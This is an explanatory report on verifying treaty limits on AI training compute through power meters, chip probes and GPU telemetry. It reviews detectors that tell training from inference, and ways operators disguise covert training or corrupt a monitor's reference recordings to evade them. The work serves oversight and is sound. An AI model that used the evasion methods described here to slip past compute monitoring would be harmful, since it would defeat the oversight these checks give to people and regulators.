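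In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which clearly covers the new model's training. It is less clear whether the definition also covers the computation the stronger model used to generate those outputs, which may have taken place earlier, at another site, as ordinary inference. If it does not, the treaty's total could omit much of the computation behind the new model.

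Scher and colleagues respond to these shortcuts with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is any training after pretraining. They count all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. A run at this limit uses about 70 megawatt-hours, the same as drawing 1 MW for three days or 100 kW for a month. This limit is ten times as demanding for power monitoring as their main limit.

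Supporters of power monitoring can fairly reply that small runs are a problem for every method that relies on counting computation. Baker and colleagues designed all six of their verification layers, which include whistleblowers and intelligence work as well as hardware, for operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They chose this scope deliberately, so that verification would not intrude on smaller projects. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would complete about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the main limit of Scher and colleagues.

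This difficulty affects some methods more than others. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that following each new chip from the factory to a monitored building still works when the threshold falls, because inspectors track chips individually. The same is true of watching chips already under control. Both methods become more expensive, since more people are able to break the rule, but neither suddenly fails below a certain size, as a search for hidden buildings by their electricity use does. The reply is therefore a better defense of power monitoring at declared sites than of a search through utility records.

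Even at a declared site, the power used by a small covert training run can fall within the measurement error. If monitoring could only show that covert compute was below 10% of the total at a site with 10,000 H100s, it could not rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every month.

Another reply is that the final run is only part of a developer's work. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. A group secretly trying to develop new capabilities would probably use several times the electricity shown in the table. This reply is weakest for fine-tuning, because a group repeating a published method on an existing model would need far fewer experiments.

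### Training spread over many sites

Ordinary training needs extremely fast connections because the chips exchange results at every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Other methods need much less communication. In the best-known family, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Sending only the most important changes, in compressed form, reduces communication further.

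The largest run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, the model that Lidin and colleagues later fine-tuned. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and at least 70 groups took part over the whole run. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging results over ordinary internet links, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, the figure was 82.1%.

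Rahman estimates that pretraining Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The base model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama-2 did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow connections.

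*Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a training run on much weaker hardware. Over 40 days, a model with 8.6 billion parameters was trained on 500 billion tokens. Volunteers supplied the 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, and could join or leave at any time. The software divided the model among the machines instead of giving each one a copy. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one-twentieth as much as Covenant-72B.

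These efficiency figures measure different things. The 94.5% for Covenant-72B shows how little time the chips spent waiting, but the separate copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, which makes each operation less useful. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend, it estimates that a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a conventional one.

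At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest conventional models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteer networks would struggle to assemble enough chips. But a treaty violator wouldn't have to match the frontier, since a run that used slightly more than twice the computation of Covenant-72B would pass 10²⁴ FLOP.

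Scattered chips still need electricity, and they need more in total because dividing the work makes training less efficient. Rahman simulated distributed training and found that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as doing it in one place. A tenfold increase, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would raise the hardware cost more than a hundredfold, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-designed conventional run with about a fifth as many operations. These results are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and then extrapolated to far larger numbers.

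The reply works best when a company links several large campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would still average hundreds of megawatts each, so dividing the run would not hide it. Companies would split a run this way because no single location can supply enough power, and Epoch AI expects them to build sites of several gigawatts first.

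The reply largely fails for small sites, because a utility sees each customer's demand, not a training run's total. Eight B200s have roughly the capacity of 18 H100s, so each group in the Covenant-72B run probably needed less than 20 kW. A 10 MW run divided equally among a hundred buildings would add 100 kW to each, too little to stand out among ordinary commercial customers. Rahman also concludes that electrical and thermal monitoring would not detect a run split across sites below the regulator's monitoring threshold.

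Dividing a training run across sites gives the verifier other ways to detect it. The operator needs more chips, so a registry that covers most of the world's supply becomes harder to evade. More sites also mean more purchases and more people who might disclose the run, and a longer run gives investigators more time. Rahman therefore recommends countering distributed training with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, inspections and conventional intelligence work, along with limits on the computing speed and memory of unregistered clusters.

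## Whether a facility meter can recognise training

A large training run at a declared site is easier to recognise than a small or scattered one. The verifier knows where the building is, has a meter on its supply, and only has to decide whether the chips are training a model or running inference. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested how well power readings can distinguish the two. In their scenario, an operator says that a site runs mainly inference, and the verifier has to judge from five minutes of readings whether it is doing a large training run instead.

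### The simulated facility

They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the readings. They modelled the power draw of AI training with the power model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each run's cycle rate is chosen at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. In every cycle the power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results, and within a run the cycle length varies randomly by about 10%.

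Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the cadence because the pace of real runs varies. One overheated GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. They cite measurements in which such problems cut training speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours.

The researchers took their training model from a source that has no inference model, so they wrote one themselves. It has a steady load at half of peak power, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and a short pulse whenever a new prompt arrives. They deliberately made the fluctuations so large that, in the frequency range the detector searches, simulated inference varies more than training does, though without a regular rhythm.

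The main job, whether training or inference, gets 90% of the computing power. In both the honest and the dishonest version of the site, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. An honest site therefore also has weak regular cycles, so the detector can't raise an alarm whenever it finds one. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second, or 6,000 in five minutes, with a random error of about 0.5%.

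### Following a line that moves

The detector first cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame it calculates a power spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. Side by side, these spectra form a spectrogram, a chart of frequency against time. A training run shows up on it as a bright line near the run's cadence. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

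The next step turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. If S(k, j) is the power in bin k of frame j, and M(j) is the median power of the 23 bins in that frame, the contrast is

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j).

A typical bin has a contrast of about 0, and a bin 7.4 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2. The detector compares each frame only with itself, so a general rise in the site's power doesn't look like a line.

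The detector then searches the map for the best path, meaning a choice of one bin in every frame. Its score is

V = (1/N) max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and "max" is the highest value over all paths. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second adds up how many bins the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ is the penalty for each bin moved, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. Dividing by N makes scores comparable between recordings of different lengths.

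Suppose a training line has a contrast of 2 throughout. If it stays in one bin, V is 2. If it moves by one bin in every frame, the path that follows it incurs 35 penalties, and V is (72 − 35)/36, or about 1.03, which is still above the alarm threshold of roughly 0.91. During inference no bin stays bright for long, so the penalties cancel most of what a path gains by jumping from one bright spot to the next. An inference recording that the study uses as an illustration has a V of 0.73.

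With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path to each bin, since a worse path to the same bin can't lead to a better overall path. This takes 23 × 23 comparisons for each of 35 steps, or about 18,500. Engineers developed this method of tracking a wandering frequency for passive sonar, and physicists later used it to search for continuous gravitational waves.

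The detector reports training when V exceeds the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of simulated recordings from an honest site would exceed it.

### How well it works on an operator who isn't hiding

Simpler tests look for a peak at one fixed frequency. One such test in the study averages the spectra of 51-second segments across the whole recording and compares the highest peak with the median. Segments of that length concentrate a steady cycle into a bin only 0.02 Hz wide. The test found 98% of the runs with a steady cadence. When the cadence typically drifted by 0.1 Hz, the peak spread over several bins and the test found only 59%. With a typical drift of 0.4 Hz, it found 23%. A stricter test, which requires the cycle to stay exactly regular for all five minutes, found at most 3% of runs even without drift, because ordinary variation from one cycle to the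 next was enough to make it fail.

The Viterbi tracker found every run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues compared it with a near-ideal test that found every run, but that test uses the exact spectra of simulated training and inference, which no real verifier would have. The tracker therefore has little room to improve in this simulation, and its performance at a real site would depend mostly on how realistic the simulation is.

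Each of these figures comes from 200 training recordings and 200 honest ones. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means two honest recordings exceeded the threshold, and a rate estimated from two cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The tracker also detected every run even when the main run's share of the power fell from 90% to 20%, the lowest share tested. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 10,000 H100s would use only about 10% of the power. The result is therefore good evidence that the tracker can detect large runs, but it doesn't cover the small covert runs that a strict treaty would also forbid.

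### The slowest meter that would do

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters. Detection stayed close to 100% with two readings a second, fell to 33% with one, and was no better than chance with one every two seconds.

A meter must also not average its readings over too long a period. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a cycle with frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

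For a 1 Hz cycle, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, while averaging over a full second leaves none because each average covers one complete cycle. In the simulation, the tracker detected 94% of runs with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. The building's power equipment must also let the cycle through. When it suppressed nearly all of the swing close to a run's cadence, the tracker detected only about half of the runs.

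The minimum of two readings a second assumes that the meter does not filter out fast cycles before sampling. At that rate, readings correctly show only cycles of up to 1 Hz, and faster ones appear at a false, lower frequency. Half of the simulated cadences are above 1 Hz, and the tracker detects them at these false frequencies. A meter that did filter out fast cycles would lose them, and would need about 3.4 readings a second.

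But leaving out the filter could cause false alarms. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes an oscillation at a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas. A grid instrument reporting 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder showed that it was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that backup power supplies in a data centre on Dominion's grid caused a two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 Hz. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record that as a 0.7 Hz cycle, well inside the range that the tracker searches. A facility meter is expected to provide ten filtered readings a second, which would avoid the problem.

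Some grid companies already have fast enough instruments. Phasor measurement units commonly report 30 times a second and, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, are accurate between 0.1 and 2 Hz. Data from a unit measuring the current on a data centre's own connection would meet the minimum, though the utility would own the instrument and the verifier would have to trust it. Ordinary consumption readings are far too infrequent. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* used half-hourly figures for 96 British data centre sites, whereas the slowest adequate meter would take 3,600 readings every half hour.

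### Operators who try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know the detector and disguise their training. They tried eight strategies at 46 settings in all, and at 43 of them the tracker still found at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. The strongest strategy they tried concealed up to 73% of the recordings.

A training run lasts for days or months, though, so the verifier can combine many recordings. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 honest recordings that score at least as high. They convert it into a factor,

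e = 1 / (2√p),

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. An ordinary recording with p = 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.7, one in the top 1% contributes 5, and one that outscores all 5,000 contributes 35. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. At an honest site the factor averages 1, and a theorem in probability then limits the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 to one in a thousand, provided that the recordings are independent of each other. Two recordings that outscore all 5,000 are enough for an alarm, so an undisguised run could trigger one within ten minutes.

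With this method, the verifier caught 44% of the runs that used the strongest strategy within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would help little, because the evidence did not grow on average for nearly all of the remaining 13%. Another strategy concealed 55% of recordings, but the verifier still caught every run within six hours.

To measure how much extra computation it takes to hide training, the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million parameters on a single chip, with and without each disguise. The strongest disguise needed 93% more computation, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings to suit it. The strategy that concealed 55% needed 267% more. With 93% more computation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on a 10 MW site would take about 56 days instead of 29.

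These overheads are less certain than the detection rates. Leading models are thousands of times larger than the one tested, and a standard formula for training efficiency predicted an overhead of 163%, but the experiment measured 267%. Kimpson and colleagues also tried only a limited set of strategies, so a determined operator might find one with a lower overhead. The detector could also improve. A version that adds up the evidence from every path, instead of using only the best one, detected the strongest strategy in 36% of recordings, up from 28%.

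### How realistic the simulation is

Real measurements partly support the training half of the simulation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows recordings of AI training loads with three shapes. One is a square wave that swings between 50% and 100% of the rated load once a second. The paper also cites reports of swings from 10% to 100%. Both swings are deeper than the 30% drop in the simulation, which would make a real run easier to detect.

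The year of readings from Dominion's grid is the most extensive real record. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the 0.4 Hz cycle in it to a single 100 MW data centre. In July 2025 the site's load swung by 10 to 15 MW, which is less than the simulation assumes for a site of that size. The cycle's frequency was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz a year later, but most often it was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. The frequency of this slow cycle varied continuously in December 2024 but was steady in 2025. The Viterbi tracker can follow continuous variation of this kind, which fixed-frequency tests can't.

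A 0.2 Hz cycle is slower than any the tracker searches for. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) also reports that measured swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. A verifier could search for slower cycles but would need longer frames, since a 16-second frame doesn't contain a full 20-second cycle.

The tracker might still detect some slow runs, because a cycle that switches abruptly between high and low power also fluctuates at multiples of its basic frequency. If the power is high for a fraction D of each cycle, then under the formula Krajacic and colleagues use, the fluctuation at twice the basic frequency is |cos πD| times as large as the one at the basic frequency. For D = 0.8 that is 81%, so a cycle of 0.2 Hz would produce a strong fluctuation at 0.4 Hz, which is inside the search range. Kimpson and colleagues did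 not test the tracker on runs this slow.

*When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same utility, describes the site as an AI training load and reports that its pattern can change completely every few days. A threshold calibrated on one week's readings may therefore not suit the next week's work. Neither paper matches the readings to a log of the jobs that ran, so the readings can't show how often a detector would be right.

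Few other public recordings exist. At a question session recorded by NASPI (2026), a North American forum on grid measurement, an engineer said that very few public load profiles come from actual facilities. The rival detector in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* has the same weakness. It looks for power swings shared by several substations, and was tested on a simulated grid with three AI data centres.

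The inference half of the simulation has less support, and it could understate or overstate how easily training can be told apart from inference. Kimpson and colleagues modelled inference as one large serving system, but a real site may run many independent ones whose fluctuations partly cancel. The total power of 100 equal, independent systems would fluctuate a tenth as much, relative to its size, as the power of one, so training would stand out more clearly. Krajacic and colleagues also expect inference to cause smaller swings than training. However, some inference might repeat much as training does. Kimpson and colleagues point to servers that only process incoming prompts under steady demand, and to large batches of work with no user waiting, such as bulk evaluations of a model.

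Better data for this half of the test is becoming available. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) uses measured power traces to model how GPUs switch between processing prompts, generating text and idling, then combines them into a load profile for a whole facility. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a dataset of GPU power readings during inference and fine-tuning. Running the tracker on profiles built from such measurements would give a more reliable false-alarm rate than the current one, and would not require access to a data centre.

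### Loads that look like training

More realistic data would not remove every source of error, because a power meter can show only that something in the building repeats the way training does. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers as better tools for the verifier than the single score V. Two combine features such as the score, the strength of the line's multiples and the similarity of successive cycles, and the third uses the shape of the power curve. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly.

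They then tried the classifiers on five simulated loads that are not training:

- a program unrelated to AI that repeats with a similar cycle
- a power controller that oscillates by itself
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals
- a calculation of how a model's parameters should change, with no step that changes them
- a complete training step whose result the software discards

Every classifier labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. No power sensor, however fast or close to the chips, could tell the discarded training step from a real one, because the chips do the same work in both cases. Kimpson and colleagues see no reason for a cheating operator to run such a load, because it would only create evidence against the operator. The unrelated program, the controller and the regular requests are a more practical worry, because an honest site might well have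 them.

The controller problem occurred on a single Nvidia A100 chip, whose power management produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, because thousands of controllers don't oscillate in step. Their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from synchronised training grows in proportion to the number. On 10,000 chips, the training swing would be a hundred times larger relative to the controller swing than on a single chip.

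Equipment outside the data centre can also leave traces in a meter's record. Krajacic and colleagues list particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters among older loads with large, regular power swings. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues attribute a disturbance in one data centre's voltage record to a nearby arc furnace. A verifier can reduce this interference by measuring the current flowing into the site instead of the voltage, which the site shares with its neighbours.

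The tracker can also raise an alarm by correctly recognising fine-tuning or small training runs that the rules permit.

### How many alarms would be genuine

How much a verifier should trust an alarm depends on how rare violations are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returns to a warning that Stefan Axelsson gave in 2000 to people who build systems for detecting computer intrusions. When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to the same problem in surveillance. If a fraction π of sites break the rule, the detector catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction q of the rest, then the share of flagged sites that are guilty is

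πd / (πd + (1 − π)q).

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites and one of them is secretly training with the strongest disguise. If every five-minute recording can raise an alarm, each honest site would produce roughly three false alarms a day, or nearly 2,900 in total. The guilty site would produce about 78 real alarms a day. Fewer than 3% of all alarms would be real, and nobody could investigate them all.

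Combining a day's recordings reduces false alarms to a manageable number. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the 999 honest sites produce about one false alarm, and the verifier has an 87% chance of catching the violator. An alarm is then genuine 47% of the time. If ten of the 1,000 sites were cheating, it would be genuine 90% of the time.

The 47% is uncertain. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, a rate of 0.15%, which would lower the share of alarms that are genuine to 37%. Because that rate is based on only three false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%, which would put the share of genuine alarms anywhere from 64% to 17%.

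Monitoring for longer than a day adds false alarms because the verifier would have to restart the calculation regularly. Without restarts, the risk of a false alarm at an honest site would stay at 0.1% indefinitely, but the product of factors there typically shrinks by 18% with each recording and is around 10⁻²⁴ after one day. If a training run started then, the product would have to recover from that entire decline before it raised an alarm. Each restart gives every honest site another chance of a false alarm, so with daily restarts, 1,000 honest sites would produce about 30 a month.

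Waiting for a second alarm would rule out most of these false alarms. If the days are independent, an honest site has only a one-in-a-million chance of false alarms on two given days. But this removes only errors due to chance, and a site with a regular batch job or a faulty controller might raise an alarm every day. If ten of the 1,000 sites had such a load, only about 7% of the first day's alarms would be genuine, and the false alarms from those ten sites would recur.

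At these odds, an alarm justifies an inquiry that takes little effort but would be a poor basis for an accusation. The verifier could first check the stored readings to see whether the alarm recurs and whether it coincides with a known cycle of the site's equipment. It could then ask the operator which job caused the pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest running a declared job on similar hardware, in a cluster that both sides have secured, to learn what its power use should look like. If the rerun has the same rhythm as the suspicious recording and gives the declared output, the operator has a good explanation.

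Work unrelated to AI needs other checks, since the verifier's tests for AI jobs may not apply to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move this work to other kinds of chips, or that the verifier could examine the code or how data moves between chips to confirm that it isn't AI. The verifier can reserve interviews with staff and a full inspection for the few cases that remain unexplained.

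These inquiries are possible only while the evidence exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect confidential data, operators might store what a rerun needs for only a short time, perhaps days. Since the strongest disguise can take a full day to detect, and a second alarm takes longer, the rules would have to require operators to keep that data at least until the verifier has decided whether to ask for it.

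## Whether sensors nearer the chips do better

A facility meter adds up the power of thousands of chips and misses changes that are much faster than the rhythm of a training run. A sensor at the chip avoids both problems. Three studies from 2026 measured how well such sensors recognise training, including training that an operator tries to disguise. These studies recorded real chips, whereas the tests of the facility meter used simulated power data.

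### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the supply current of a single H200 while it ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The chip ran one kind of inference and three kinds of training on each model. They also recorded 25 other conditions, including sorting, copying data and idling. They made ten five-second recordings of each condition, 930 in total.

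They calculated 30 features of each trace, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how often the chip goes quiet. None of the features depends on the overall strength of the signal, so the detector can't label a trace as training just because the power draw is high. The detector is a random forest, which classifies by majority vote among many decision trees. It first determines whether the trace shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. It classified 97% of traces correctly on models left out of its training data. Labelling every trace as training, the most common type, would have been correct for 55%.

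Training is easiest to recognise by its optimizer update, which inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the chip during this phase, briefly making its fluctuations weaker and lower in frequency.

They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four disguises on all 17 models. A detector trained only on the ordinary recordings caught one disguise every time but the hardest only 30% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, they added three of the disguises to the training data and tested the detector on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the hardest 48% to 88% of the time. An unfamiliar model was less of a problem than an unfamiliar disguise. When the training data included the hardest disguise but not the model being tested, the detector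 caught that disguise 86% to 100% of the time.

In the hardest disguise, the update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changes features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for the brief dip, and detection rose to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure doesn't measure how well the detector would handle a new one. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on the original recordings, but it added some on recordings held back from the tuning.

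The hardest disguise reduced training speed by 34% to 69% on the four models for which the study reports slowdowns, so a run would take 1.5 to 3.3 times as long. These figures probably understate what the operator gives up. They compare the disguise with full fine-tuning, but the disguise uses a lighter method that is normally much faster and can change only part of the model.

The recordings also made the detector's task easier, because every training trace contained at least one complete update. The inference traces covered prompt processing but not text generation, and serving a chatbot involves both.

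### Readings from inside the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's own counters instead of a probe, which provides a single, very fast signal. Once a second, it recorded nine values from each GPU, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic with the rest of the computer. The data covered 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Some runs used servers with eight GPUs.

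The classifier, also a random forest, judges 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right 98.2% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. If that rate held for every 30-second period, a single chip being used honestly would set off about 90 false alarms a day.

The 98.2% figure includes disguised training, but the classifier had been trained on other runs with the same disguises. To test it on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they designed disguises that exploited weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

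A classifier trained only on ordinary work caught two of the families less than 10% of the time. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. When tested on a family left out of its training data, the classifier averaged 92% accuracy across the families. Accuracy was below 90% for five of them and only 43% for the hardest.

In that hardest case, the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues instead that a treaty should assume the operator knows how the detector works, because rival states would only accept one that both could inspect. The post is right about treaties, but a cloud company checking its own customers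 has a better chance of keeping its classifier secret, so the higher figures are more relevant there.

Gargiulo and Kulp compare their 48% to 88% with this 43% and suggest that the faster probe makes hiding much harder. The comparison isn't strong evidence for that, because only the evaders in the telemetry study had examined the classifier, and the two studies used different models, software and chips. Nobody has tested both sensors on the same disguised runs.

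The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises on training spread over several GPUs in one server, and the classifier caught each at least 99.6% of the time, even when its own training data didn't include that disguise. They attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips during training. None of the nine readings measures the fast links between GPUs directly, so the classifier must have detected that traffic through its effects on those readings. All of these results assume that the operator can't falsify the counters.

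### Recognising training or checking a declaration

Both detectors learn from examples what AI training looks like. Scher and Thiergart gave two reasons why this may fail against a hostile state. First, the site's models, software and perhaps chips may differ from those the verifier used to train the detector. Second, a state that controls all the software can reshape the signal, perhaps without more than doubling the training time.

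They proposed comparing the chips' activity with recordings of permitted work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were running a permitted job and record its signature. They would later check that the chips' activity still matched a recorded signature, without further access to the code. Hidden training can escape the first kind of detector just by no longer looking like training, but to escape this check it would have to look like a particular permitted job.

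Scher and Thiergart think the method is practical because a few large inference jobs will probably occupy many of the world's AI chips. The access would still be sensitive. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limits on their communication with home. Inspectors would also need to see more code whenever the operator introduced a new kind of job.

In November 2026, Kimpson tested this approach with a probe on an H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was processing prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson scored the recordings with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual recording ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson trained the forest only on permitted work and set the alarm threshold so that 95% of a separate set of permitted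 recordings scored below it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it continuously, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden in permitted inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step began.

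The false-alarm result is weaker than it seems, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours of permitted work. The monitor raised one alarm during the idle time and none in the other 28 minutes, when the chip was generating text, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. The margin was also thin. Permitted work scored 0.39 to 0.68, the threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run closest to permitted work had windows scoring as low as 0.658.

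For comparison, Kimpson trained an ordinary classifier on labelled examples of training from the same chip. The classifier also detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the same 28 minutes. So the two methods detected training about equally well when both could learn from the monitored chip.

The classifier was less reliable when its training examples came from elsewhere. Kimpson trained two classifiers on the recordings Gargiulo and Kulp published and applied them to the new data. The first, trained on both disguised training and ordinary work, caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. The second, trained only on ordinary work, made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the three shared-chip runs. A verifier couldn't have predicted either result from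 the training data.

Training a classifier on more varied examples might make it reliable on unfamiliar GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it recognised undisguised work with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A verifier that uses a classifier therefore needs examples from many kinds of hardware, and probably many kinds of software too.

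Checking against a declaration doesn't require those examples, but an alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, while the classifier raised no alarm. Those alarms are correct only if the rules require the operator to declare all work.

The better method depends on the site. A data centre that serves a few models for months at a time could declare all its work and let inspectors record it. A cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like could not do this, so a classifier would suit it better, even though classifiers have trouble with workloads disguised in new ways.

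*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper, tested a detector that learns only from examples of training. The detector's reference was a set of power readings from one GPU training Llama models. Readings from training Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the reference. Readings from inference and from training an image-recognition network were farther away, and those from training BERT, an older language model, were near the boundary. This design could help confirm that a declared training run is what the operator says it is. It is less suitable for finding hidden training, because an operator hiding a run will try to make it look unlike the reference.

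### Why a bad reference can go unnoticed

Kimpson's check uses one set of recordings to train the monitor on permitted work and another to set the alarm threshold. If the inspectors leave idling out of both, the alarm is on for 99.97% of the time the chip idles. That makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors can see the fault and correct it.

The result is very different if idling is missing from the teaching set but present in the threshold set. The monitor then gives idling high scores because it has no examples of it. Since 95% of the threshold set must pass, the threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. In Kimpson's test, this monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, while the working monitor raised one, so anyone comparing the two only by false alarms would have chosen the wrong monitor.

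An operator can also corrupt the reference by running training while the inspectors make their recordings. The monitor then either learns to treat training as permitted work or ends up with a higher threshold. In some of Kimpson's tests, a few per cent of training in the reference was enough to hide a run, and the monitor flagged permitted work less often than before.

Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures but not others. The monitor with the idling fault flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so one test would reveal the problem. But when the threshold set contained a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing every window of one hidden run.

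A classifier is less vulnerable to this kind of sabotage because the verifier can record its examples on its own chips, where the operator can't tamper with them. But those examples may not match the operator's hardware and software. The reruns on similar, secured hardware that Baker and colleagues suggest are a compromise, but the signatures recorded there would still have to be valid for the operator's chips.

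### Chip, rack or building

Placing sensors farther from the chips reduces the number needed but mixes more work into each reading. The table shows this for a site with 10,000 chips, assuming eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack. It leaves out the power used by cooling and other equipment. Including that power would reduce the shares further.

| Position of sensor | Sensors needed | Chips per sensor | One chip's share of the reading |
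|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Server | 1,250 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Rack | about 310 | 32 | 3% |
| Building | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

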